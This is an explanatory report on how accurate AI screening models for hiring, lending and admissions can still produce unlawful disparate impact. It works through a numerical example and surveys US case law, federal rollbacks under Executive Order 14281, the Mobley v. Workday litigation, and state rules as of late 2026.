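# When accurate prediction and nondiscrimination law conflict in AI systems for hiring, credit and admissions

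## How a prediction can be accurate and still discriminate unlawfully

An AI system that helps choose employees, borrowers or students works by prediction. A developer collects records of past applicants, showing what the organisation knew about them when they applied and how they turned out. The developer then trains a model to predict a recorded result, called the outcome label. This may be a supervisor's rating in hiring, a default in lending, or a past decision to admit in admissions. The model scores each new applicant, and the organisation usually selects those who rank highest.

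In the United States, anti-discrimination law forbids organisations to base hiring, credit and admissions decisions on race, sex and certain other traits. Some statutes also forbid neutral rules that shut out a protected group without a good enough reason. Predicting accurately and obeying the law often go together, since a bank that turns away sound borrowers because of their race loses money and breaks the law. But when past discrimination has shaped the records a model learns from, the model can match those records closely and still exclude people whom the law protects.

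A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the organisation accepts. If an employer hires 30 of a group's 100 applicants, that group's selection rate is 30 percent. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected trait. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, addresses still carry much of the information about race even after it is deleted from the data.

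### A worked example

A hypothetical employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, only 50 can do the job. The employer's supervisors rate every capable worker from group A as good, but only 35 of every 50 capable workers from group B. They never rate a worker who lacks the ability as good. A developer trains a model on years of these ratings. Its inputs are a skills test that identifies capable people without error and a postcode that reveals the applicant's group.

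The best possible model scores each applicant by their probability of getting a good rating. Capable applicants from group A are certain to get one, so they score 1.0. Capable applicants from group B have a 35 in 50 chance, so they score 0.7. Everyone else scores 0. These scores are accurate, since seven in ten capable B workers really would get a good rating from these supervisors. But the employer has 50 jobs to fill, and when it hires in order of score, all 50 go to applicants from group A.

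| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Would receive a good rating | 50 | 35 |
| Score of a capable applicant | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hires when the employer ranks by score | 50 | 0 |
| Hires under an even split | 25 | 25 |

Suppose the employer instead hires 25 capable people from each group. All 25 from group A get good ratings, as do 70 percent of the 25 from group B, or 17.5 on average. That makes 42.5 good ratings from 50 hires, or 85 percent, compared with 100 percent when the employer ranked by score. Measured accuracy, meaning how well the selection predicts the outcome label, has dropped by 15 percentage points. The quality of the workforce has not changed, because all 50 hires can do the job in both cases.

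Much of the problem comes from the postcode. Without it, the model can use only the skills test, so every capable applicant gets the same score of 0.85 (85 of the 100 capable people got good ratings). The employer must then choose among them some other way. A lottery would select about 25 from each group, with a measured accuracy of 85 percent. The postcode therefore adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, all from predicting which capable workers the supervisors will mark down.

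The harm also depends on the number of jobs. The supervisors rate 15 of the 50 capable people in group B unfairly, yet the ranking excludes all 50. With 75 jobs, the employer would hire 50 people from group A and 25 from group B. With 100 jobs, it would hire everyone who can do the work, and the disparity would disappear even though the ratings were just as biased. A modest bias in the record can exclude an entire group when an employer ranks many applicants for few openings, which is when screening software is most attractive.

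### Three ways past discrimination enters the data

The problem in the example is label error, a mistake in the recorded outcome that is more common for one group than for another. The supervisors' ratings understate what group B can do. Accurate ratings would eliminate the problem, because every capable applicant would score 1.0 and the postcode would add nothing to the prediction.

With inherited disadvantage, by contrast, the groups really do differ in the outcome, past discrimination helped cause the difference, and the data record it correctly. In a second version of the example, supervisors rate everyone fairly, but only 35 people in group B can do the job because the schools open to them taught less. An employer with 85 openings hires all the capable applicants, 50 from group A and 35 from group B, so the selection rates are 50 and 35 percent. Because the labels are correct, relabelling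 cannot close the gap. An employer who wants to fill these jobs with equal numbers from each group has to hire some people who cannot yet do them. Any remedy has to come from schooling or training, or from a different idea of what the employer owes applicants.

In both situations, supervisors record 50 good workers from group A and 35 from group B, so a developer who has only the ratings cannot tell whether 15 capable people received bad ratings or whether those 15 could not do the job. The example avoids this problem by assuming a perfect skills test, which real employers don't have. Much of the dispute over AI and discrimination is about which of the two situations produced the data.

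The third route is missing outcomes, which nobody observes because the organisation rejected the person. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its loan officers once turned away most applicants from a certain district, its records contain few repayment outcomes from there, and the developer must guess how likely applicants from that district are to repay. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, calls a broader form of this problem representation bias. It occurs when training data includes too many or too few people of a certain kind, which skews the system's results for the population it later evaluates.

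The worked example starts with no missing outcomes, but it would soon produce them. Once the employer hires only from group A, supervisors stop rating anyone from group B. The employer then gets no new evidence that could show the score of 0.7 was too low, and every later version of the model will depend on the old ratings. Meanwhile, the employer's figures will look excellent because everyone it hires gets a good rating.

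### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of the two main theories of discrimination in American law, means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2010), which contains the core of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". It is enough for the trait to be a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons, and business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination.

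Disparate impact law prohibits a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can justify the rule.

The legal theory that fits the worked example depends on how the postcode got into the model. If a manager chose it to keep group B out, that is disparate treatment, and accurate predictions would not be a defense. More often, a developer feeds in every available field and training gives weight to whatever improves the fit, so nobody has a motive that a court could examine. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that plaintiffs typically rely on disparate impact against automated systems for this reason. It adds that some lawyers think a model with a protected trait among its inputs should face a disparate-treatment claim, and that some have begun to ask the same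 about "reasoning" models, which write out steps that look like a statement of intent.

### Griggs, Wards Cove and the Act of 1991

Disparate impact entered employment law through a dispute at a power plant in North Carolina. According to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, a case brief for law students, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers only in its labour department before the Civil Rights Act. The best-paid worker there earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for the better departments. According to Bains, it added two written aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect. Black workers sued, but the lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, and it even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school.

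In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Employers could not use neutral tests that operated to "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination. The standard was business necessity, which meant that an employer had to show that a requirement that excluded Black applicants was related to job performance. Duke Power had no such evidence. It had adopted both requirements without serious study because its managers thought they would improve the workforce in general. Employees without diplomas or test scores who already worked in the departments concerned were doing satisfactory work and winning promotion.

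In *Griggs*, the gap in test results reflected a real, inherited disadvantage. The Court traced it to the inferior education that Black people in North Carolina had received in segregated schools, and recalled that two years earlier, in *Gaston County v. United States*, it had barred a literacy test for voters there on the same ground. But the Court did not hold that this history was enough to make a requirement unlawful. Burger wrote that Congress had not meant "to guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications". The diploma requirement and the tests were unlawful because nobody had shown that they were related to the work. If Duke Power had shown that people with higher scores did the jobs better, the effect of segregated schooling on those scores would not by itself have decided the case.

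The Duke Power case is of limited help here because the company had never checked its tests against any outcome. The developer of a hiring model has checked its predictions against an outcome thousands of times and can produce the figures. A court must now decide whether that outcome is the right one to predict.

Eighteen years later the Court made such claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of those in other jobs were white. A court of appeals had accepted that contrast as initial proof of disparate impact, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The majority feared that employers who faced liability for raw imbalances would turn to racial quotas, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department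 opinion. The Court required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed.

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which declares that *Wards Cove* had "weakened the scope and effectiveness" of civil rights protection. The Act added disparate impact to the text of Title VII for the first time and returned the burden of proving business necessity to the employer. It did not define "business necessity" or "job related", but referred to *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove* for their meaning. The lack of definitions has left room for argument, and the Office of Legal Counsel now reads the defence to require only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose.

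Congress kept the rule that plaintiffs must single out a particular practice, with one exception. If a plaintiff can show that the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A plaintiff could try to use this exception against a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score, where no single input accounts for the result.

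The same Act bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to remove a disparity. In the worked example, adding 0.3 to the score of every capable applicant from group B would exactly undo the supervisors' error, but it is the kind of adjustment the Act forbids for a test. Removing the postcode has the same average effect without adjusting any scores.

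### The three steps, applied to the example

A disparate-impact case under Title VII now has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties at each one.

The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. This is easy in the example, where the selection rate is 50 percent for group A and zero for group B. Courts generally compare the people an employer selects with those who were qualified and available, not with the population at large. Bains notes that they typically look for a disparity that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. Here the qualified pool has 50 people from each group, so the probability that 50 random hires from it would all come from group A is about 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>.

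The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978) contain a cruder but more widely used test, the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, adopted it with three other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the example has selection rates of zero and 50 percent, so it fails with a ratio of zero, the lowest possible. An even split gives a ratio of 1 and passes. With 50 jobs, the least even division that still passes is 27 from group A and 23 from group B, a ratio of 0.85; at 28 and 22 the ratio is 0.79. The 27–23 division has a measured accuracy of 86.2 percent, so complying with the rule would appear to reduce measured accuracy by nearly 14 points, although all 50 hires could do the job.

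The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines list exceptions to it. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 45 percent pass the rule at a ratio of 0.9, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Conversely, an employer who hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another fails the rule at a ratio of 0.6, but the sample is too small to prove anything. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC's 2026 regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind the guidelines.

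Once the plaintiff has shown an impact, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The usual evidence is validation, or proof that a test or score predicts or measures what the job requires. The EEOC accepts evidence that scores correlate with important elements of job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. The employer in the example will offer the first kind, since everyone the model selects gets a good rating.

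The plaintiff can reply that a supervisor's rating is only a record of performance, not the performance itself. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, puts the test for any screening device in terms that go back to *Griggs*: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The skills test does, but the difference between 1.0 and 0.7 measures only the habits of supervisors. The guidelines give this reply some support because they require separate justification for the way an employer uses a score. Evidence that is good enough for a pass mark may not be good enough for a ranking. If the employer used the model as a pass mark, all 100 capable applicants would get through, and group B is excluded only when the employer ranks them.

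If the employer succeeds at that stage, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. In the example, the obvious alternative is to keep the skills test and drop the postcode. The EEOC compares procedures by whether they are "substantially equally valid". The alternative predicts the ratings with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the employer's model, and the employer will argue that no court should force it to accept such a loss. But the two are equally accurate at predicting the ability to do the job. The outcome can therefore depend on which kind of accuracy the court considers, and the employer's data can show only accuracy against the ratings.

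An actual plaintiff would have a harder time finding the alternative. Cen and colleagues imagine a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. The plaintiff cannot afford to collect training data or pay for the computing power to train a rival model of similar quality. When she asks the employer for its data or for access to its model, it invokes trade secrets and the privacy of its users. She bears the burden of proof at this step, so she loses even if a better model exists and the developer could have found it.

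In the version of the example with inherited disadvantage, selection rates of 50 and 35 percent give a ratio of 0.7, below four-fifths, so the plaintiff passes the first step. The employer then shows that its test identifies the people who can do the work, and in this version it does. An alternative that fills the same 85 jobs more evenly would have to include people who lack the skill, so the plaintiff will probably lose unless the employer can train them at little cost. Title VII expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance, and disparate-impact law in this form addresses label error far more readily than the consequences of unequal schooling.

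### The statutes for each field

Title VII covers only work. Other federal statutes apply to the other decisions for which organisations use these models:

- Employment: Title VII for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, with separate Acts for age and disability.
- Credit: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- Housing: the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which also covers home loans.
- Education: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for race and national origin in federally funded programmes, and Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 for sex.

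Bains counts all of these among the laws that forbid unjustified disparate impact, usually through three similar steps, though the details and burdens of proof vary. The federal government has since abandoned much of that position, and the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

### Four views of the conflict

People who accept every number in the worked example can still disagree about what the employer should do. Some think a model's accuracy in predicting a legitimate business outcome justifies its use, and that the law should not penalise the employer for the disparity that remains. Others think the recorded outcome is wrong, and that the employer should correct it before anyone treats a prediction of it as a measure of merit. A third group thinks developers have a duty to search for a model that predicts equally well with less disparate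 impact, and to use it. A fourth thinks legislatures and the people affected must decide how to balance prediction and inclusion, because this is a public choice that technical methods cannot settle.

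## Which disparate-impact laws still apply to AI systems, and who can be sued

These four views matter in court only where someone can still bring a disparate-impact claim. Since April 2025 the federal government has tried to end such claims, but its power to end each type depends on its legal basis. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress can remove it, unless the courts hold it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court read the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate-impact claims, and no agency can overrule that reading. Under Title VI, the claims rested only on agency regulations, many of which have now been withdrawn.

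| Statute | Decisions it covers | Source of disparate-impact claims | Who can still sue | Federal position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Hiring and employment | Text of the statute | Applicants, workers and the EEOC | The President has ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcement |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment of people aged 40 and over | Supreme Court decision of 2005 | Workers, and applicants in some courts | Same as for Title VII |
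| Fair Housing Act | Home loans, sales and rentals | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | Borrowers, buyers and tenants | The housing department proposes to withdraw its rules |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Disputed | Borrowers can try | A new regulation denies that the claim exists |
| Title VI | Admissions and other federally funded programmes | Agency regulations | No private person | Several agencies have withdrawn their regulations |

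### Executive Order 14281

President Donald Trump signed the order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" on April 23, 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. It required the Justice Department and the chair of the EEOC to review their open cases and stop those that relied on this theory of liability. It also told the Attorney General to list state laws that impose disparate-impact liability and determine whether federal law overrides them.

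An executive order binds agencies but generally does not change the law that courts apply, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains in *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026), a briefing for lenders. Agency regulations also carry less weight in court than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, even where the wording is ambiguous. A judge can therefore reject either an old regulation that recognised disparate impact or a new one that denies it.

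The agencies' withdrawal still matters in practice because the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a rejected applicant usually has to sue first and then ask for them. A former EEOC administrative judge told HR Dive (2026), a trade news site, that disparate impact was part of most of the discrimination cases the agency pursued before the order. Private lawyers, states and cities can still sue employers for disparate impact, but they must now investigate the models themselves.

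### Hiring

A rejected applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, whether or not the agency supports it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges, which left the workers who had filed them to sue on their own. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII guides the executive branch but does not bind courts.

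The EEOC is also close to withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. Courts never had to follow the guidelines, and Title VII's three steps would still apply if they were withdrawn. But the statute does not specify how an employer should validate a test, as the guidelines have for nearly fifty years. Without them, judges would have more discretion in deciding what evidence shows that a model is job related.

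The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act but gave employers an easier defence than business necessity. An employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

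Courts disagree about whether the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims or only employees. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Chicago and Atlanta, have ruled against applicants, so an older applicant rejected by a hiring model in either city has no federal disparate-impact claim for age. A federal court in San Francisco has allowed an applicant to bring such a claim.

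### Credit and housing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other traits, but its text does not mention effects. The effects test came from Regulation B, which implements the Act. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* traces the test to 1977, when the Federal Reserve Board added it based on the Act's legislative history. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the regulation, says the Fed was wrong to add it. The amended regulation, published on April 22, 2026 and in force since July 21, states that the Act "does not authorize disparate impact claims".

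The Bureau has an arguable case, although nearly fifty years of consistent regulation count against it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), another law firm's briefing, no federal appeals court appears to have settled the question either, though the Sixth Circuit assumed in 2005 that such claims exist.

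The new rule keeps liability for disparate treatment, including the use of a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait. A lender still breaks the law if it uses postcodes because they track race, but it faces much less legal risk if its training process gives weight to postcodes because they predict default. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that claims will now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails and other documents. Consumer advocates objected that this would make discrimination harder to prove as lenders turn to AI.

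Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, together with an advocacy group and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that test lending models for bias. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a lawyers' blog, reports that they did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The parties will file their last briefs on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

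The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Both suits also challenge the rule's changes to other protections, including its limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Borrowers can still sue a lender directly under the Act and ask the judge to interpret it independently. But the Act protects lenders who follow the Bureau's regulations in good faith, even if a court later strikes those regulations down. Lawyers disagree about how much risk lenders still face. The Act allows five years to sue, and Baker Donelson warns that a future administration could review what lenders do today. Venable thinks regulators are unlikely to pursue lenders for unintentional effects from a period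 when Regulation B did not prohibit them.

Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that this Act permits disparate-impact claims, and private individuals can bring them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026 but has not yet issued a final rule. In the proposal, HUD (2026) argues that its past rules presumed discrimination "when any variance in outcomes exists among protected classes". This overstates the rules, under which a disparity was only the first step of a claim. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that the department does not call the claims invalid and leaves their interpretation to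 the courts.

A bank could therefore use the same inputs in a mortgage model and a car-loan model, produce the same disparity in both, and face a well-established federal claim only over the mortgages. Venable expects mortgage lenders to keep testing their models for disparate impact, but thinks some other lenders will test less, partly to avoid producing analyses that a plaintiff could use against them. Less testing would leave less evidence about what those lenders' models do.

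The Federal Trade Commission enforces the credit statute against many nonbank lenders and has a general power over unfair business practices. In August 2026 it gave up disparate-impact cases too. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race.

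### Admissions

Federal agencies wrote Title VI's disparate-impact rules and enforced them, ultimately by threatening to withhold funding from universities and other recipients of federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce these rules. A student who suspected that an admissions formula had an unjustified racial effect could therefore complain to the government but could not sue the university on that basis.

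The government has now largely closed that route. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations without asking for public comment. The Harvard programme lists the transport, interior, commerce and agriculture departments among those that did the same, and the Labor Department has since followed. The most important change for admissions came in July 2026, when the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule. It will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

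The Justice Department's rule still allows data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent. A university remains liable if it adopts a model to exclude a racial group, but it faces little risk under Title VI if it trains a model on its old admission decisions and unknowingly reproduces the preferences of past admissions officers.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A major American lawsuit over AI hiring is against a software vendor, Workday, whose platform many large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He applied for one job shortly before 1 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, which suggested that no person had read the application.

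Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed because federal employment law counts an employer's agents as employers. She reasoned that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role of rejecting applicants to Workday's software. The complaint described a tool that recommended some applicants and rejected others. Selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not make the seller an agent. The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, so the case has continued on disparate impact.

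If other courts accept this reasoning, plaintiffs can sue a much more useful defendant, the vendor. The vendor has records from thousands of employers and controls the model, while a single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a statistical pattern and may know little about how the software works. A single judgment against the vendor could also change the tool for all of its customers.

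On May 16, 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found that using Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was a common policy. She also found that the applicants could use shared evidence to address whether the system has a disparate impact on older people, even though they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that if so, it was because the plaintiffs had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale. After the parties exchange evidence, Workday can try to show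 that the applicants' situations are too different for one case.

Workday then argued that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims for age, citing the decisions of the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Judge Lin rejected that argument on March 6, 2026. She followed a 2017 ruling from her own district, which *Loper Bright* did not undermine because the ruling had not depended on deference to an agency (HR Dive, 2026). She also found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, could still disagree.

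In the same order she dismissed some claims under California law. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff who had survived cancer and has asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software could disadvantage that person. They filed a new version of the complaint alleging that Workday's tools used gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, in effect as proxies for illness.

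The judge let most of the new version proceed in June 2026. Many of the plaintiffs neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there, but she held that they could sue under the state's employment law for now because they alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a law firm's podcast, reports that she also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. Under California law, an agent that carries out employment functions can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She let the disability claim continue, dismissed a late claim of bias against Asian American applicants, and struck allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

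The court has not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs must still prove that the tools cause a disparity, and Workday can still dispute that it acted as anyone's agent. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would be a strong answer to a claim of disparate treatment but is a weak one to a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can cause a disparity without using protected characteristics, as the postcode in the worked example shows.

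### The Earnest settlement

State attorneys general can bring cases that federal agencies no longer pursue. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting violated the state's consumer protection law and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Earnest settled without admitting the allegations.

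The main complaint was about the model's use of the Cohort Default Rate, the share of borrowers from a given college who default on their federal student loans. The Attorney General alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or get worse terms. An applicant with a good income and a clean credit history could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. A college's default rate may well help predict whether an individual will default, so removing it could reduce the model's measured accuracy. But the rate also reflects how much money students' families had, so it is a proxy that brings inherited disadvantage into the credit model.

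Her office also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its own staff and had never tested the models for disparate impact. Another rule automatically rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card, which allegedly risked discrimination by national origin. The company agreed to stop using the default rate, test its models for unfair outcomes, and set up written procedures for overseeing the models.

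The settlement shows what a state regulator considers unlawful, but it is not a precedent, because no judge tested the allegations or heard a defence based on the default rate's predictive value. It also came a year before the new Regulation B took effect. If a state brought the same case today, the lender would probably cite that regulation against the federal claim, and the state would have to rely more on its own law.

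### State law in California, New Jersey and Illinois

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). These protections help someone rejected by a model more in some states than in others.

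California's Fair Employment and Housing Act allows private disparate-impact suits over jobs and housing. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 expressly apply it to automated decision systems in employment. Employers must keep these systems' data for four years, which preserves evidence for applicants who sue. Courts can also consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. New York City goes further by requiring bias audits of some hiring tools. California law offers less protection for ordinary consumer loans. Venable cites the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act as a basis for private suits over discriminatory effects, but the California Supreme Court held in 1991 that the Act generally requires proof of intentional discrimination.

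New Jersey has the most ambitious disparate-impact rule. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted the rule on December 15, 2025, and it covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026 (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). According to the association, a plaintiff can rely on census or national figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not have to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

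That last provision could matter a great deal for AI because it makes the company, which has the data and computing power, responsible for searching for an alternative. Under Title VII, that burden falls on the plaintiff. A lender would need to have searched for other models before the case began to have evidence to show the court.

The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to take race into account, which the Constitution and federal credit law forbid. Its lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) say the rule threatens firms that use "neutral, merit-based underwriting and leasing standards". They also argue that New Jersey discarded limits the Supreme Court set in *Inclusive Communities* to keep disparate-impact law from leading to racial balancing. The objection to population figures has some force, because a lender compared against the census can be blamed for differences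 in who applies. No judge had ruled on these arguments when the association sued.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI from January 1, 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions if doing so has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, and it must tell workers when it uses AI in these decisions. The amendment also bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The employer in the worked example would have trouble complying with this ban if groups A and B differ by race or sex, because race or sex would then be all its model learns from the postcode. But the amendment does not specify whether an employer breaks the ban when its model learns to use the proxy without anyone intending it. It also has no business-necessity defence of its own, so courts will have to decide whether the usual one applies.

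### Colorado's repealed duty of care

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The law covered decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing and several other services. Companies that used such systems had to assess their effects every year. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so rejected applicants could not sue under it. The legislature later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

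In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI law. In *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued, among other things, that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to change their models' output to suit the state's views on discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated equal protection. The law did not treat using AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as discrimination, so the department said it pressed companies to avoid unequal results while letting them favour some groups over others.

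The legislature passed SB 26-189 in May 2026, before the court had decided either argument. The act replaced the duty of care with disclosure duties that begin in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision will be able to get an explanation, correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to review the outcome.

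These rights will help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they offer less to the capable group B applicants in the worked example, whose files are accurate. They might learn from an explanation that their postcode counted against them, but the new law does not require the company to stop using postcodes. To make it stop, they would need Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, which still apply.

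### Accuracy as a defence in court

No court appears to have decided whether an AI model's measured accuracy is enough to establish business necessity. *Mobley* is the case most likely to settle this, but its nationwide collective concerns age. For those claims, Workday would need to show only a reasonable factor other than age, so the judge could rule on that defence without considering business necessity. The race claims under Title VII would raise the question directly if they reach trial. The lawsuits over Regulation B and the New Jersey rule concern whether governments may adopt or abolish disparate-impact rules, so they are unlikely to settle how a model could satisfy one.

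Judges will have to start from older cases about written tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests with a study showing that scores correlated with supervisors' rankings of workers. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used. A plaintiff could make the same objection to a model trained on supervisors' ratings, even if it predicts those ratings accurately.

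## The view that an accurate predictor is its own justification

If a plaintiff can successfully challenge an accurate model by questioning how supervisors chose their ratings, an employer can never be sure that its evidence is good enough. People who think accuracy is enough to justify a model consider this unfair. They believe a firm that predicts a legitimate business outcome well has done what the law can reasonably require and should not be held responsible for a disparity it did not create.

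In the version of the worked example with inherited disadvantage, 15 fewer people in group B can do the job because their schools taught them less. The employer did not run those schools, and if the law makes it pay for the difference, the cost of a public failure falls on whichever firm happens to be hiring.

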